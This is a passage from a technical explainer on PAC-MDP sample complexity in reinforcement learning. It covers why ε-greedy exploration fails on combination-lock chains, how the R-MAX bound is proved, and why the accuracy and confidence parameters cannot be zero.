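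The example stays hard only if the discount factor rises with the length of the chain. For n links, γ = 1 − 1/n is enough, and the optimal value at the start is then roughly n/3. The number of states is n + 1 and 1/(1−γ) is n, while A, ε and δ stay fixed. The random agent's number of poor steps grows as 2^n, which eventually exceeds any polynomial in these quantities.

A more common rule than acting entirely at random is to take the action with the highest estimate most of the time and a random action with some small probability. This rule is usually called ε-greedy, but Langford writes β for the probability to avoid confusion with the accuracy ε. Langford states that in some MDPs, with probability at least 1/2, the rule needs on the order of A^S explorations to find a near-optimal policy. The proof uses a lock of this kind. Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) also note in *Reward-Free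 Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* that many naive approaches to exploration need exponentially many samples.

The rule can even do worse than choosing actions at random. Liu and Brunskill (2018), in *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient*, note that in a lock, greedy actions may undo the agent's progress for a very long time. If the greedy action is always wrong and β is 0.1, an agent with two actions advances with probability 0.05 instead of 0.5. Its chance of making 20 correct choices in a row falls from about one in a million to about one in 10²⁶.

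Oh and Iyengar found something similar in experiments on a gentler chain, where a wrong move takes the agent back only one state. Moves go the opposite way with probability 0.2. The leftmost state gives a reward of 0.001 and the rightmost gives 1. Over 10,000 steps on a chain of 10 states, Q-learning with the greedy rule collected an average reward of about 2,435, and Delayed Q-learning collected 4,325. On a chain of 50 states, Q-learning collected about 3 and Delayed Q-learning 532. Oh and Iyengar's own algorithm, which adds a bonus for actions that lead towards unfamiliar states, collected 5,581 at its best setting.

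The more likely cause of that collapse is the tiny reward on the left, which makes going left the greedy choice for an agent that has not yet found anything better. Random movement alone does not explain the collapse, because an agent that chose left or right with equal probability would reach the far end of the 50-state chain in about 2,500 steps on average.

### Random action that never stops

Under Kakade's definition, constant random exploration has another problem, even after the agent has learned everything. In the earlier environment with one state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0, suppose the agent knows which action is better but still acts at random on a tenth of its steps. It picks the wrong action 5% of the time, so its value is 9.5 instead of 10. This gap of 0.5 is larger than ε = 0.1, so every step is poor and the number of poor steps is infinite.

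A small enough β avoids this. With γ = 0.9, one random action reduces value by at most 10, and the discount weights of all present and future steps add up to 10. If β is 0.001, the total expected loss is at most 0.001 × 10 × 10 = 0.1, which is within ε. But an agent that acts randomly once in 1,000 steps explores very slowly. The alternative is to explore a lot at first and then stop, which works only if the agent has seen enough by then.

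### When simple exploration suffices

This is easy in some environments. With a single state and N actions, as Jamieson notes, the agent can try each action on the order of 1/ε² times and pick the best. It never has to reach another state before making its next observation.

Liu and Brunskill study environments with many states. Their agent acts at random for a fixed number of steps while running Q-learning, then switches permanently to the greedy policy. The required length of the random phase depends on the covering length, which is the number of steps within which an agent starting from any state has at least a 50% chance of trying every action in every state. Even-Dar and Mansour had shown that Q-learning needs only polynomial time if the covering length is polynomial.

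Liu and Brunskill bound the covering length using φ(s), the long-run share of time a random walker spends in state s, and a measure of how narrow the walk's worst bottleneck is. A main factor in their bound is the sum of 1/φ(s) over all states. If failed or blocked moves in the ten-by-ten grid leave the agent where it is, a random walker spends 1% of its time in each square, so the sum is 100 × 100 = 10,000. The 20-link lock has only 21 states, but the walker's share of time halves with each link, so the sum is about 3.1 million.

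Liu and Brunskill also identify a condition, "locally symmetric actions", that rules out such tiny shares. It requires that, for any two states, the actions leading from the first to the second can be paired one-to-one with actions that lead back with the same probability. Most grid worlds satisfy this condition.

Bottlenecks can also make random exploration too slow. If the two halves of a grid connect only by a one-in-a-billion chance, a random walker may spend equal time in every square in the long run, but reaching that point takes too long to be useful. If some region has no way out, the bound does not apply at all. Random exploration followed by greedy behaviour is therefore efficient only on a restricted class of environments. It is not PAC-MDP under the 2009 definition, which covers every finite MDP, including combination locks.

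Liu and Brunskill use the same ideas to suggest why the greedy rule with some random actions succeeds in some Atari games and not in others. In a simplified version of Pong, the player can undo any change in the ball's angle with a suitable hit, so the game roughly satisfies the symmetry condition. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must get through a series of rooms full of traps, and dying sends the player back to the start, much like a wrong move in a combination lock.

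## How a polynomial sample bound is proved: the R-MAX algorithm

A PAC-MDP algorithm must meet one polynomial bound in every finite MDP. This requires a proof, because no number of test runs can establish it. The best-known proof is for R-MAX, a short algorithm that Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) introduced in *R-max*. R-MAX treats every action the agent has not yet tried often enough as if it led to the highest possible reward forever.

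Researchers call this optimism in the face of uncertainty. Several earlier algorithms had used it, and a 1996 survey of reinforcement learning listed it among ad hoc techniques. Brafman and Tennenholtz justified it formally, but their analysis, like that of E³, used average reward and mixing times. Kakade then adapted the proof to bound the number of poor steps, and Strehl and colleagues generalized his argument into a theorem that also covers algorithms very different from R-MAX.

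### The algorithm

R-MAX takes a whole number m as an input. A state-action pair is "known" once the agent has tried it m times and "unknown" until then. The agent counts its visits to each pair and records the rewards and next states that follow. It then works like this:

1. At the start, every estimate Q(s,a) equals 1/(1−γ), the highest possible value, which is 10 in the ten-by-ten grid.
2. At each step, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate in its current state.
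3. If that pair is unknown, the agent adds the result to its records.
4. When a pair reaches m visits, the agent works out its average reward R̂(s,a) and the share T̂(s′|s,a) of visits that led to each next state. It then solves its model again to get new estimates.

Solving the model means finding numbers that satisfy

Q(s,a) = R̂(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} T̂(s′|s,a) max_b Q(s′,b) for every known pair

Q(s,a) = 1/(1−γ) for every unknown pair

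The agent uses only the first m observations of each pair, so the model changes at most SA times in an endless run. (A later section deals with the computation that each change takes.)

In the earlier one-state environment, action a always gives 0.5 and action b gives 1 with probability 0.9. Suppose m is 100 and the agent chooses a when the estimates tie. Both estimates start at 10, so the agent takes a 100 times. Its estimate for a then becomes 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5, because the model's value for b is still 10. The agent switches to b and takes it 100 times, so an early 0 from b no longer does any harm. If the average reward for b is 0.9, the estimate for b falls to 9 and the one for a to 0.5 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.6, and the agent takes b from then on.

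With many states, the same rule makes the agent plan its exploration. Suppose it can get a reward of 0.5 on every step by staying on its present square, which is worth 5, and the nearest unknown pair is five reliable but unrewarded moves away. In the model, the trip is worth 0.9⁵ × 10, or about 5.9, so the agent goes. If the reward for staying were 0.7 per step, worth 7, the agent would stay, and it might never try that pair. It would lose nothing by this, because even the best possible outcome of the trip is worth less than staying.

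An R-MAX agent always follows the best policy for its current model, which may lead it to explore or to exploit, and it can't tell which it is doing. E³, by contrast, chooses explicitly between the two. Brafman and Tennenholtz avoided an explicit choice because they were also studying games, in which an opponent influences where the agent ends up and may prevent it from exploring when it has decided to.

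### Three conditions

The theorem of Strehl and colleagues applies to any algorithm that keeps an estimate for each state-action pair and always takes the action with the highest estimate in the current state. At each step there must also be a set K of known pairs that depends only on the history so far. K can change only when an estimate changes or when the agent takes an action whose pair is not in K, which they call an escape.

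The proof compares three MDPs, which differ in how they treat known and unknown pairs:

| | Known pairs | Unknown pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The real environment, M | true rewards and transitions | true rewards and transitions |
| The known state-action MDP, M_K | true rewards and transitions | worth exactly the agent's current estimate |
| R-MAX's own model | estimated rewards and transitions | worth 1/(1−γ) |

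Nobody ever builds M_K. It exists only in the proof, as a halfway point between the environment and the agent's model.

Write V_t(s) for the agent's highest estimate in state s at step t. With probability at least 1−δ, three conditions must hold throughout the run:

- Optimism: V_t(s) is at least V*(s) − ε in every state.
- Accuracy: V_t(s) exceeds the value that the agent's current greedy policy has in M_K by at most ε.
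- Bounded learning: the number of changes to the estimates plus the number of escapes is at most some number ζ (the Greek letter zeta).

It follows that, with probability at least 1−2δ, the agent's value is within 4ε of optimal on all but

O( (Vmax · ζ / (ε(1−γ))) · ln(1/δ) · ln(1/(ε(1−γ))) )

steps. Vmax is an upper limit on the optimal values and the estimates, which is 1/(1−γ) if the agent has no better information.

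Two bad algorithms show why the list needs both optimism and bounded learning. An agent that never lowers any estimate from 10 and never counts a pair as known is optimistic. It is also accurate in the required sense, because every pair in M_K is then worth 10 by definition. But each of its steps is an escape, so no finite ζ exists. The unlucky agent from the first section, which stopped choosing action b after seeing a single 0 from it, fails on optimism instead, because its estimate of 5 is far below the optimal 9. If both pairs count as known, that estimate is accurate for the policy it follows, whose value is 5, and the agent has stopped learning.

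### Acting well or learning something

The proof looks ahead from step t over a limited number of steps,

H = (1/(1−γ)) · ln(1/(ε(1−γ)))

which is about 46 in the running example. All the rewards beyond H steps are together worth at most ε, so the proof can ignore them at that price. Let p be the probability that the agent escapes or changes an estimate within those H steps. In R-MAX, estimates change only after a visit to an unknown pair, so p is simply the probability of an escape.

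While the agent stays among known pairs, the real environment and M_K are identical, and it collects the same rewards in both. They differ only after an escape, when the agent's value in M_K may be very high and its real rewards may be nothing. The proof allows for a loss of up to 2Vmax in that case. The agent's real value is therefore at least its value in M_K, minus ε for the ignored rewards and minus 2Vmax · p for possible escapes. By accuracy, its value in M_K is at least V_t(s) − ε. By optimism, V_t(s) is at least V*(s) − ε. Adding these up gives

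V^A ≥ V* − 3ε − 2Vmax · p

where V^A is the agent's real value at step t.

If p is below ε/(2Vmax), the last term is less than ε and the agent is within 4ε of optimal. Running the algorithm with ε/4 in place of ε reduces this gap to ε and changes only the constant in the bound. In the running example, ε/(2Vmax) is 0.1/20 = 0.005, so the agent is within 0.4 of optimal whenever its chance of escaping in the next 46 steps is below 0.005.

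If p is higher than that, the step may be poor, but the agent then has at least a one in 200 chance of escaping within 46 steps. The proof treats those 46 steps as one toss of a weighted coin, with an escape as heads. With probability at least 1−δ, getting k heads from a coin that lands heads with probability p takes on the order of (k/p) · ln(1/δ) tosses. This is one of the places where δ enters the bound. The whole run can contain at most ζ heads, so it can contain only about ζ · (2Vmax/ε) · ln(1/δ) such tosses. Each toss lasts H steps, and multiplying the number of tosses by H gives the theorem's bound.

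The agent therefore cannot keep acting badly without a substantial chance of learning something, and it has only a limited amount to learn. Brafman and Tennenholtz explain the same idea in terms of an opponent. The opponent can stop the agent learning only by keeping it among known pairs, where its predictions are right. The agent then receives about as much reward as it expected, which is close to the best it could have received because its expectations were optimistic.

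The argument also applies to the divided grid from earlier. Once the agent has learned the first half, it has about a one in 20 million chance of slipping through the wall within 46 steps. That is far below one in 200, so its steps count as good even though half the grid is still unknown.

The theorem also covers algorithms that don't use a model, and K need not be defined by visit counts. Strehl and colleagues apply it to Delayed Q-learning, which stores no transition probabilities. There, K contains the pairs whose value estimates would barely fall if recalculated with the true rewards and transitions.

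### Similar models have similar values

The accuracy of R-MAX depends on whether estimates from m visits are good enough to plan with. A small error in a transition probability could grow over a long plan. A result usually called the simulation lemma bounds this growth, and Kearns and Singh proved an early version of it for E³.

In the version that Strehl and colleagues use, two MDPs have the same states and actions. For every pair, their average rewards differ by at most x, and their transition probabilities, with the differences added up over all next states, also differ by at most x. If

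x = C · ε(1−γ)/Vmax

for a certain constant C, then every stationary policy has values in the two MDPs that differ by at most ε. With Vmax = 1/(1−γ), x is proportional to ε(1−γ)². In the running example that is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, leaving out the constant.

Brafman and Tennenholtz prove their version by replacing the real environment with the model one step at a time. They fix a policy and consider all the paths the agent might follow over T steps in the real environment. They then replace the real probabilities with the model's for the first step, then for the first two steps, and so on until all T steps use the model's. Each replacement changes the probabilities of the paths by at most the error in a single step, so T replacements change them by at most T times that error.

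With discounting, 1/(1−γ) replaces T. A per-step error of 0.001 over about 10 steps, with up to 10 units of value at stake, can therefore change a policy's value by about 0.001 × 10 × 10 = 0.1, which is the ε of the example.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) derives the largest error that can occur. The usual lemma overstates it considerably when the model is poor or γ is close to 1. But as the model's error shrinks to zero, the usual lemma becomes the best possible linear bound. R-MAX needs errors of around a thousandth, so the sharper result would save very little in the grid.

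### From visits to a bound

It remains to find how many visits make the estimates this accurate. After m samples from a distribution over S next states, the total error in the estimated probabilities is, with high probability, at most about √(S/m), ignoring constants and logarithms. Setting this equal to ε(1−γ)² gives

m ≈ S/(ε²(1−γ)⁴)

The factor S appears because the errors add up over all possible next states. The average rewards need fewer samples because each is a single number. In the running example, m is 100/(0.01 × 0.0001), or 10⁸, so the agent has to try an action in a square a hundred million times before that pair counts as known.

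This calculation assumes independent samples, but the agent gathers its own data, so what happens on one visit to a state may affect whether the agent ever returns. Strehl and colleagues point out that the standard inequalities still hold, because the Markov property ensures that the next transition has the same probabilities on every visit, however the agent got there.

R-MAX then meets all three conditions. It is optimistic because replacing a real pair with a perfect one can only raise the optimal value. The optimal value in M_K is therefore at least V*, and the agent's model is close to M_K. Its accuracy follows from the simulation lemma. As for bounded learning, each escape adds one to a count that stops at m, and there are SA counts, so

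ζ ≤ SA · m ≈ S²A/(ε²(1−γ)⁴)

or 4×10¹⁰ in the running example. The theorem multiplies this by Vmax/(ε(1−γ)), which equals 1/(ε(1−γ)²), or 1,000. The result is

Õ( S²A / (ε³(1−γ)⁶) )

which comes to 4×10¹³ steps in the grid. A later section traces the six factors of 1/(1−γ). The figure leaves out all constants and logarithms, and restoring just the logarithms in the published bound makes it about 15 times larger.

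The value of m depends a good deal on the analysis. Brafman and Tennenholtz set it to the larger of (4STRmax/ε)³ and a second term, which is usually much smaller. S is the number of states, T is the number of steps the agent plans ahead, Rmax is the largest reward and ε refers to average reward. With S = 100, T = 10, Rmax = 1 and ε = 0.01, the first term is 6.4×10¹⁶ visits to each state-action pair. Kakade's threshold, ignoring constants and logarithms, is ST²/ε², which is 10⁸ for the same numbers.

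The algorithm is almost the same, so the difference comes from the proofs. Brafman and Tennenholtz required each transition probability to be accurate to within a tolerance that shrinks as the number of states grows, while Kakade limited only the total error for each state-action pair. Brafman and Tennenholtz's treatment of sampling error also makes the threshold grow with the cube of the required precision, when the square is enough.

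Even Kakade's threshold may be stricter than necessary. It requires an accurate model, and Kakade asks whether this is too stringent, since the agent needs only a good policy, which is a weaker requirement. Requiring an accurate model puts S² instead of S in the bound, because R-MAX has to estimate all S²A transition probabilities well.

### Is a bound this large any use?

At one step per second, 4×10¹³ steps would take about 1.3 million years. Brafman and Tennenholtz admitted to having "little intuition about how well R-max will perform in practice". They wrote that practical environments are likely to have enormous numbers of states and long mixing times, and that a guarantee polynomial in these quantities is therefore unlikely to be useful there.

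This number is an upper bound rather than a forecast. It covers the worst environment with 100 states and 4 actions, and the proof adds slack at several points, for instance by assuming that every escape could reduce the value by the full 2Vmax. Strehl and colleagues prove a much smaller lower bound. Under two simplifying assumptions about the algorithm, some MDPs force it to take on the order of (SA/ε²) · ln(S/δ) poor steps. Without the logarithm, this is 40,000 in the running example, nine orders of magnitude below the upper bound.

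Randomness also accounts for much of the bound's size. If moves in the grid never failed and rewards never varied, one visit would be enough to know a pair. In this deterministic case, Kakade proves a bound of SAT poor steps for agents that plan T steps ahead. With T = 46, that is 18,400 steps, or about five hours at one step per second.

The objection applies more strongly to m than to the final bound, because m is an input to the algorithm and slack in the proof therefore changes what the agent does. Until a state-action pair has been visited m times, R-MAX ignores everything it has observed there. In the environment where one action always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, the formula gives m = 10⁶, so R-MAX can take the worthless action a million times before it lowers its estimate. Rao and Whiteson (2012), in *V-MAX*, blame this for R-MAX's often poor performance in practice.

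Their algorithm, V-MAX, is optimistic only about the visits still to come. After n of the m visits, its estimate is

Q(s,a) = (n/m) · (estimate from the data) + (1 − n/m) · Vmax

Trying the worthless action once lowers its estimate from 10 to 9.999999. The rewarding action's estimate stays at 10, so the agent never tries the worthless one again. Rao and Whiteson prove the same sample complexity bound for V-MAX as for R-MAX.

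They also compared several algorithms on SixArms, a small test environment with seven states and six actions in which the best state is hard to reach. Each run lasted 25,000 steps, and they tried values of m up to 2,000. For an accuracy of 1% of the largest possible value, the formula above gives an m of about 28 million, more than a thousand times the number of steps in a run. For R-MAX to learn something in 25,000 steps, m has to be far too small for the theorem to apply.

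V-MAX collected far more reward than R-MAX on SixArms, despite having the same bound. Szita and Szepesvári's algorithm, MoR-MAX, performed worst even though it has the best bound. Ignoring logarithms, its bound is smaller than R-MAX's by a factor of S/ε, or 1,000 in the grid. MoR-MAX keeps collecting new batches of m samples for each pair and switches to a new batch whenever that batch gives a lower value. An unlucky batch can therefore make it stop choosing a good action, and Rao and Whiteson explain that avoiding this generally requires a larger m and too much exploration at the start. They tested only two environments, one of which they designed, but a single case is enough to show that a smaller worst-case bound doesn't guarantee a better algorithm.

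In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) made a much larger comparison to test whether such bounds can at least predict which environments are hard. They computed complete tables of states and transitions for 155 deterministic environments, including Atari games and small grid worlds. They found that earlier sample complexity bounds correlated poorly with the success of deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks and usually explores at random.

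A different property was more informative. In about two-thirds of the environments, an agent could act optimally by always choosing the action that would be best if all its later actions were random. PPO, a popular deep reinforcement learning algorithm, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of the 104 environments with this property, but in only 15 of the 51 without it.

This is weaker evidence against R-MAX than it may look, since PPO is a different algorithm and a bound for one need not predict the performance of the other. But it does point to a limitation of R-MAX's bound. Laidlaw and colleagues give the bound in deterministic environments as SAT, which doesn't depend on where the rewards are. Two games of the same size and length therefore have the same bound, even if one can be won by pressing buttons at random and the other takes a hundred exact moves.

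### Optimism and prior knowledge

Strehl and colleagues accept that their bounds can be too conservative, but they defend the analysis partly because it explains why optimism works. Optimism had already succeeded in experiments, and the theorem sets out what an optimistic algorithm needs to succeed in every finite MDP, which helps in designing better ones. For example, Rao and Whiteson created V-MAX by reducing R-MAX's optimism, then used much the same proof to check that they had not reduced it too much.

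They also argue that users can tighten the bound with what they already know. An admissible heuristic is a function U(s,a) that is never below the true optimal value of taking action a in state s. R-MAX can use U(s,a) in place of 1/(1−γ) for unknown pairs, and its bound then becomes

Õ( Vmax³ · S · N / (ε³(1−γ)³) )

where N is the number of pairs for which U(s,a) is at least V*(s) − ε. With high probability, the agent never tries any of the other pairs, because some other action in the same state always looks better.

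Suppose the user knows that the only reward in the grid is a single 1 for reaching a goal. No value can then exceed 1, so Vmax falls from 10 to 1 and the bound from 4×10¹³ to 4×10¹⁰. If the user also knows enough about the layout to rule out three of the four moves in every square, N falls from 400 to 100 and the bound to 10¹⁰.

However, the heuristic U must be a true upper bound. If U is too low for the best action, the agent may never try that action, and the proof fails because the agent's estimates are no longer optimistic. Even plain R-MAX requires knowing the highest possible reward. Brafman and Tennenholtz suggest that an agent without this knowledge could start with a guess and raise the guess whenever it receives a reward as large. They caution that a guess that is too low may not encourage enough exploration.

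Knowledge about transitions also lowers the bound. Strehl and colleagues note that one factor of S disappears when the number of possible next states has a fixed limit. In the grid, a move can lead to at most five squares, counting the agent's current one. Without prior knowledge about rewards, this limit would reduce the grid's bound from 4×10¹³ to 4×10¹¹, again leaving out constants and logarithms.

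A recent algorithm based on R-MAX saves samples by using the structure of the task. Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, study tasks whose rewards depend on what the agent has done before, such as visiting three marked squares in a set order. A small automaton tracks the agent's progress. If the automaton has four states, plain R-MAX has to treat each of the 400 combinations of square and progress as a separate state, which leaves it 1,600 state-action pairs to learn, each needing m visits.

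But a move between squares works the same way whatever the agent has already done. The new algorithm, QR-Max, therefore learns the 400 ordinary pairs once and reuses them at every stage of the task. To learn how the automaton moves, it needs at most one observation for each of the 400 combinations. Trapasso and colleagues prove that QR-Max is PAC-MDP by the same argument about known pairs and escapes, but with fewer things to learn. On five maps, each with seven tasks, QR-Max needed one to two orders of magnitude fewer samples than R-MAX.

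## The accuracy and confidence parameters

If ε and δ were both zero, an algorithm would have to behave exactly optimally with certainty, which no algorithm can do. Strehl and Li give a reason for each parameter. Finite experience never identifies the optimal policy with complete confidence, so the definition allows a shortfall of ε. Noise can also mislead any algorithm about how its environment works, so the definition allows a failure probability of δ.

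### Why ε cannot be zero

Suppose an environment has one state and two actions. Action a gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and action b does so slightly more often, with probability 0.5 + Δ. An agent needs on the order of 1/Δ² tries to tell which action is better, because the random error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of tries. That is about 10,000 tries if Δ is 0.01 and about a trillion if Δ is a millionth.

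With ε = 0, every step on which the agent takes the worse action, a, would be poor, however small Δ is. The bound would have to grow as Δ shrinks, but the polynomial isn't allowed to depend on Δ. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, always taking a lowers the value by 10Δ, which is less than ε when Δ is below 0.01, so the agent doesn't need to detect differences that small.

The same tolerance lets the agent ignore very unlikely events. In the divided grid, the mistakes that the agent will probably make after crossing the wall lower its current value very slightly. With ε = 0, these mistakes would make every step before the crossing count as poor, even if the agent behaved perfectly in the half it knew.

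### Why δ cannot be zero

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, an algorithm would have to take at most B poor steps on every run, for some fixed number B. No algorithm can guarantee this, as two environments, X and Y, show. In both, action a always gives a reward of 0.5. Action b gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 in X and 0.1 in Y. Taking a in X or b in Y loses 0.4 on average, so any such step is poor.

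Any record of 2B + 1 steps that the algorithm might produce contains more than B uses of a or more than B uses of b. If it contains more than B uses of a, the algorithm exceeds its limit in environment X. If it contains more than B uses of b, the algorithm exceeds its limit in environment Y. Every such record has some chance of occurring in both environments, since b can give a reward or no reward in either. The algorithm therefore has a probability above zero of exceeding its limit in X or in Y.

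But that probability can be extremely small. Suppose R-MAX runs in environment X and takes action a whenever its estimates tie. It will settle on a if b gives a reward on at most half of its first m tries. The chance of this is one in ten for m = 1, about one in 600 for m = 10, and about one in 10²³ for m = 100.

### What the confidence parameter covers

The probability 1−δ is over the randomness of a run in one fixed environment, which comes from the rewards, the transitions and any random choices the algorithm makes. If δ = 0.05, the bound holds on at least 95% of runs in each environment, not just in 95% of environments. This is true even if somebody who knows the algorithm picks the worst possible MDP for it, as long as they pick it before the run begins.

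The allowance δ also covers the whole run. With δ = 0.05, the probability that the count ever exceeds the bound is at most 5%, even in an endless run.

The guarantee does not cover failing runs. If R-MAX settles on action a in environment X, it keeps choosing a forever, because it learns only from the first m tries. It also can't detect the failure. If b gave a reward on four of ten tries, preferring a is wrong in environment X but would be right if b's true reward rate were 40%, and the agent's record is the same in both cases.

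### From one estimate to all of them

A proof has to show that misleading data are rare enough, and it usually starts with a single estimate. Hoeffding's inequality concerns the average of m independent rewards between 0 and 1. The probability that this average is wrong by x or more is at most 2e^(−2mx²). If a proof allows this estimate a failure probability of δ′, it can set the expression equal to δ′ and solve for the number of visits:

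m = ln(2/δ′) / (2x²)

The tolerance x is proportional to ε, so the required number of visits scales as 1/ε². It depends on δ′ only logarithmically. In the running example, x is about 0.001, leaving out a constant. With δ′ = 0.05, the formula gives about 1.8 million visits.

That would make one estimate reliable, but the simulation lemma requires accurate estimates of both the rewards and the transitions for all 400 state-action pairs, which is 800 estimates. If each had a 5% chance of being wrong, about 40 would be wrong per run on average.

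The usual remedy is the union bound. The probability that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. Strehl and colleagues therefore divide δ equally among the estimates:

δ′ = δ/(2SA)

In the grid this is 0.05/800, or one in 16,000. Making the failure probability 800 times smaller raises the number of visits needed for a reward estimate from 1.8 million to 5.2 million, which is less than three times as many.

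The transition estimates need more data. Their error, added up over all next states, is twice the largest error in the probability of landing in any particular set of states. With S states there are 2^S − 2 sets to check, leaving out the empty set and the set of all states. Strehl and colleagues cite an information-theoretic proof for the resulting formula, but one can also get it by applying Hoeffding's inequality to each set and the union bound to all of them:

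m = (2/x²) · [ln(2^S − 2) + ln(1/δ′)]

For the grid, the terms in the brackets are about 69 and 10, and m is about 160 million. The first term is only about 69, even though there are more than 10³⁰ sets of states, because the logarithm of 2^S is proportional to S. This logarithm produces the factor of S in R-MAX's visit threshold.

It also means that R-MAX needs only slightly more samples for extra confidence at this stage. Reducing δ from 0.05 to one in a million raises the 10 to about 20 but does not change the 69, so m increases by only 14%.

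The confidence parameter enters the proof once more, in the argument that treats each stretch of H steps as the toss of a weighted coin. Even if all the estimates are accurate, the agent may have an unlucky series of tosses and take unusually long to reach the pairs it doesn't know. Allowing for this multiplies the bound by ln(1/δ). The final bound therefore contains

(S + ln(SA/δ)) · ln(1/δ)

and reducing δ from 0.05 to one in a million makes it about five times larger.

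### Keeping the list of bad events finite

The union bound works only if the failure probabilities add up to no more than δ. If an algorithm kept making new estimates forever, each with the same chance of error, the sum would eventually exceed any δ. R-MAX avoids this by estimating each state-action pair once. Delayed Q-learning limits how often it may try to update its value estimates. In the grid, the limit is about 480 million attempts. Each attempt's share of δ is then about 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹, but the logarithm in the algorithm's visit threshold is still only 24.

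The list is even longer for model-based interval estimation (MBIE), which Strehl and Littman analyse. A confidence interval is a range that contains the true value with a chosen probability. MBIE recomputes its intervals after each of the first m visits to a pair, then plans with the most favourable model that fits inside them. It may therefore compute 2SAm intervals, or 80 billion in the grid if m is 10⁸. The logarithm of 2SAm/δ is then 28, compared with about 10 for the corresponding figure in R-MAX.

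Strehl and Littman say that this makes their bound slightly worse than R-MAX's, but MBIE can drop a bad action as soon as the action's interval rules it out, without waiting for m visits. They tested both algorithms on SixArms, the small environment that Rao and Whiteson later used, choosing the settings by search instead of calculating them from δ. Here too, the algorithm with the slightly worse bound learned faster. MBIE quickly ruled out low-reward actions, while R-MAX, depending on m, either settled on a poor policy too early or wasted many trials on clearly bad actions.

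### When samples are not independent

Hoeffding's inequality assumes independent samples, but the samples an agent collects in a single run aren't quite independent. Strehl and Littman show how badly this assumption can fail in an environment with three states and one action. State 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 leads to state 1 or state 3 with equal probability, and state 3 leads only to itself.

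Suppose the agent waits until it has visited state 2 ten times before estimating the probability of going from there to state 1. To make ten visits, it must have gone back to state 1 after each of the first nine. Its estimate is therefore always 0.9 or 1, although the true probability is 0.5.

But only one run in 512 includes ten visits to state 2, and in the rest the agent never makes the estimate. With ten independent draws, the chance of an estimate of 0.9 or more would be 11 in 1,024, or about one in 93, so the dependence between samples has made a bad estimate less likely.

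Strehl and Littman prove that this holds in general. To observe a given list of m outcomes for a state-action pair, the agent must make each visit and then get the listed outcome. Each visit occurs with probability at most 1, and once it occurs, the Markov property ensures that its outcome has the usual probability, whatever happened earlier. The product of these probabilities is therefore at most the probability of drawing the same list independently. Summing over all misleading lists shows that the agent is no more likely to be misled than an observer with m independent samples.

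Strehl and colleagues express the same idea in terms of martingales. On each visit, subtract the true probability of some next state from 1 if the agent went there and from 0 if it didn't. Given everything that happened before, the expected result is zero. A sequence with this property is called a martingale difference sequence, and its terms tend to cancel out much as independent errors do. By Azuma's lemma, if no term is larger than b in size, the probability that k of them add up to more than a is at most

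e^(−a²/(2b²k))

With b = 1, the bound for an average of m terms being off by x is e^(−mx²/2). The exponent is smaller than Hoeffding's by a constant factor, so m must be larger by a constant factor, but m still depends only logarithmically on δ.

### ln(1/δ) and 1/δ

These proofs give much stronger bounds than the 2009 definition requires. The definition allows any polynomial in 1/δ, while R-MAX's bound grows at most with the square of ln(1/δ). At δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3 and 1/δ is 20. At δ = 0.000001, they are about 14 and 1,000,000.

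The difference matters when many runs must all succeed. Suppose a company deploys 1,000 robots, each learning separately, and wants a 95% chance that none of them exceeds its bound. By the union bound, it can set δ to 0.05/1,000 for each robot. Compared with the single-robot case, this multiplies ln(1/δ) by about 3.3 and 1/δ by 1,000.

Like Szita and Szepesvári, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues rule out the looser version by requiring a polynomial in log(1/δ).

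The looser version does admit an algorithm with a bound only on its average number of poor steps. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with expected value at most B reaches B/δ with probability at most δ. Suppose an algorithm makes 1,000 poor steps on average. If more than 5% of its runs had 20,000 poor steps or more, those runs alone would bring the average above 1,000. The algorithm therefore stays below 20,000 with probability at least 0.95. For a failure probability of one in a million, the same reasoning gives a much weaker bound of a billion poor steps.

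So a polynomial bound B on the expected count satisfies the 2009 definition, with 1/δ as an extra factor. The reverse doesn't hold, because R-MAX has some chance of settling on the wrong action forever, even if only one in 10²³, and any chance of an infinite count makes the expected count infinite. A high-probability guarantee is better at making long runs of mistakes rare, but a guarantee on the expected count also limits how bad the rare cases can be.

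### Only one attempt

Valiant's definition also allows bounds that are polynomial in 1/δ, where δ is the failure probability, but this does little harm because a learner that fails fairly often can try again. Suppose a learner with a reset finds a good policy on half its attempts. The chance that 20 independent attempts all fail is less than one in a million. The learner can then test the 20 policies from the same start state and keep the best. The number of attempts grows with ln(1/δ), and by Hoeffding's inequality, so does the length of each test. Repetition can therefore replace a factor of 1/δ in the bound with a logarithmic dependence.

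A generative model makes this just as easy. Jamieson notes in *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model* that the queries are independent, so the learner can discard its data and draw a fresh set at any time.

When an agent learns in one unbroken run, each attempt begins where the last one ended, and the agent may be unable to return to an earlier state. It may therefore be unable to compare two policies, since that requires trying both from the same state. It also has no clear point at which to end one attempt and start another, because the poor steps can come at any time.

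The algorithm therefore has to make failure unlikely on its only attempt. R-MAX does this by trying each action more often before using its estimates. This takes about as little extra experience as repetition would have, because the chance of a misleading average falls exponentially with the number of tries.

### A lower bound from hidden bandits

It might still be possible for a cleverer algorithm to avoid the factors 1/ε² and ln(1/δ) altogether. For algorithms that meet two assumptions, the lower bound of Strehl and colleagues rules this out:

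(SA/ε²) · ln(S/δ)

The best lower bound before this, which Kakade had proved, grew only in proportion to 1/ε.

The proof relies on a simpler problem, the multi-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown average payoffs. Earlier work had shown that with n arms, on the order of (n/ε²) · ln(1/δ) trials are enough to find an arm within ε of the best, with probability at least 1−δ. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2004) proved in *The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* that no method of choosing trials can reduce the average number needed by more than a constant factor.

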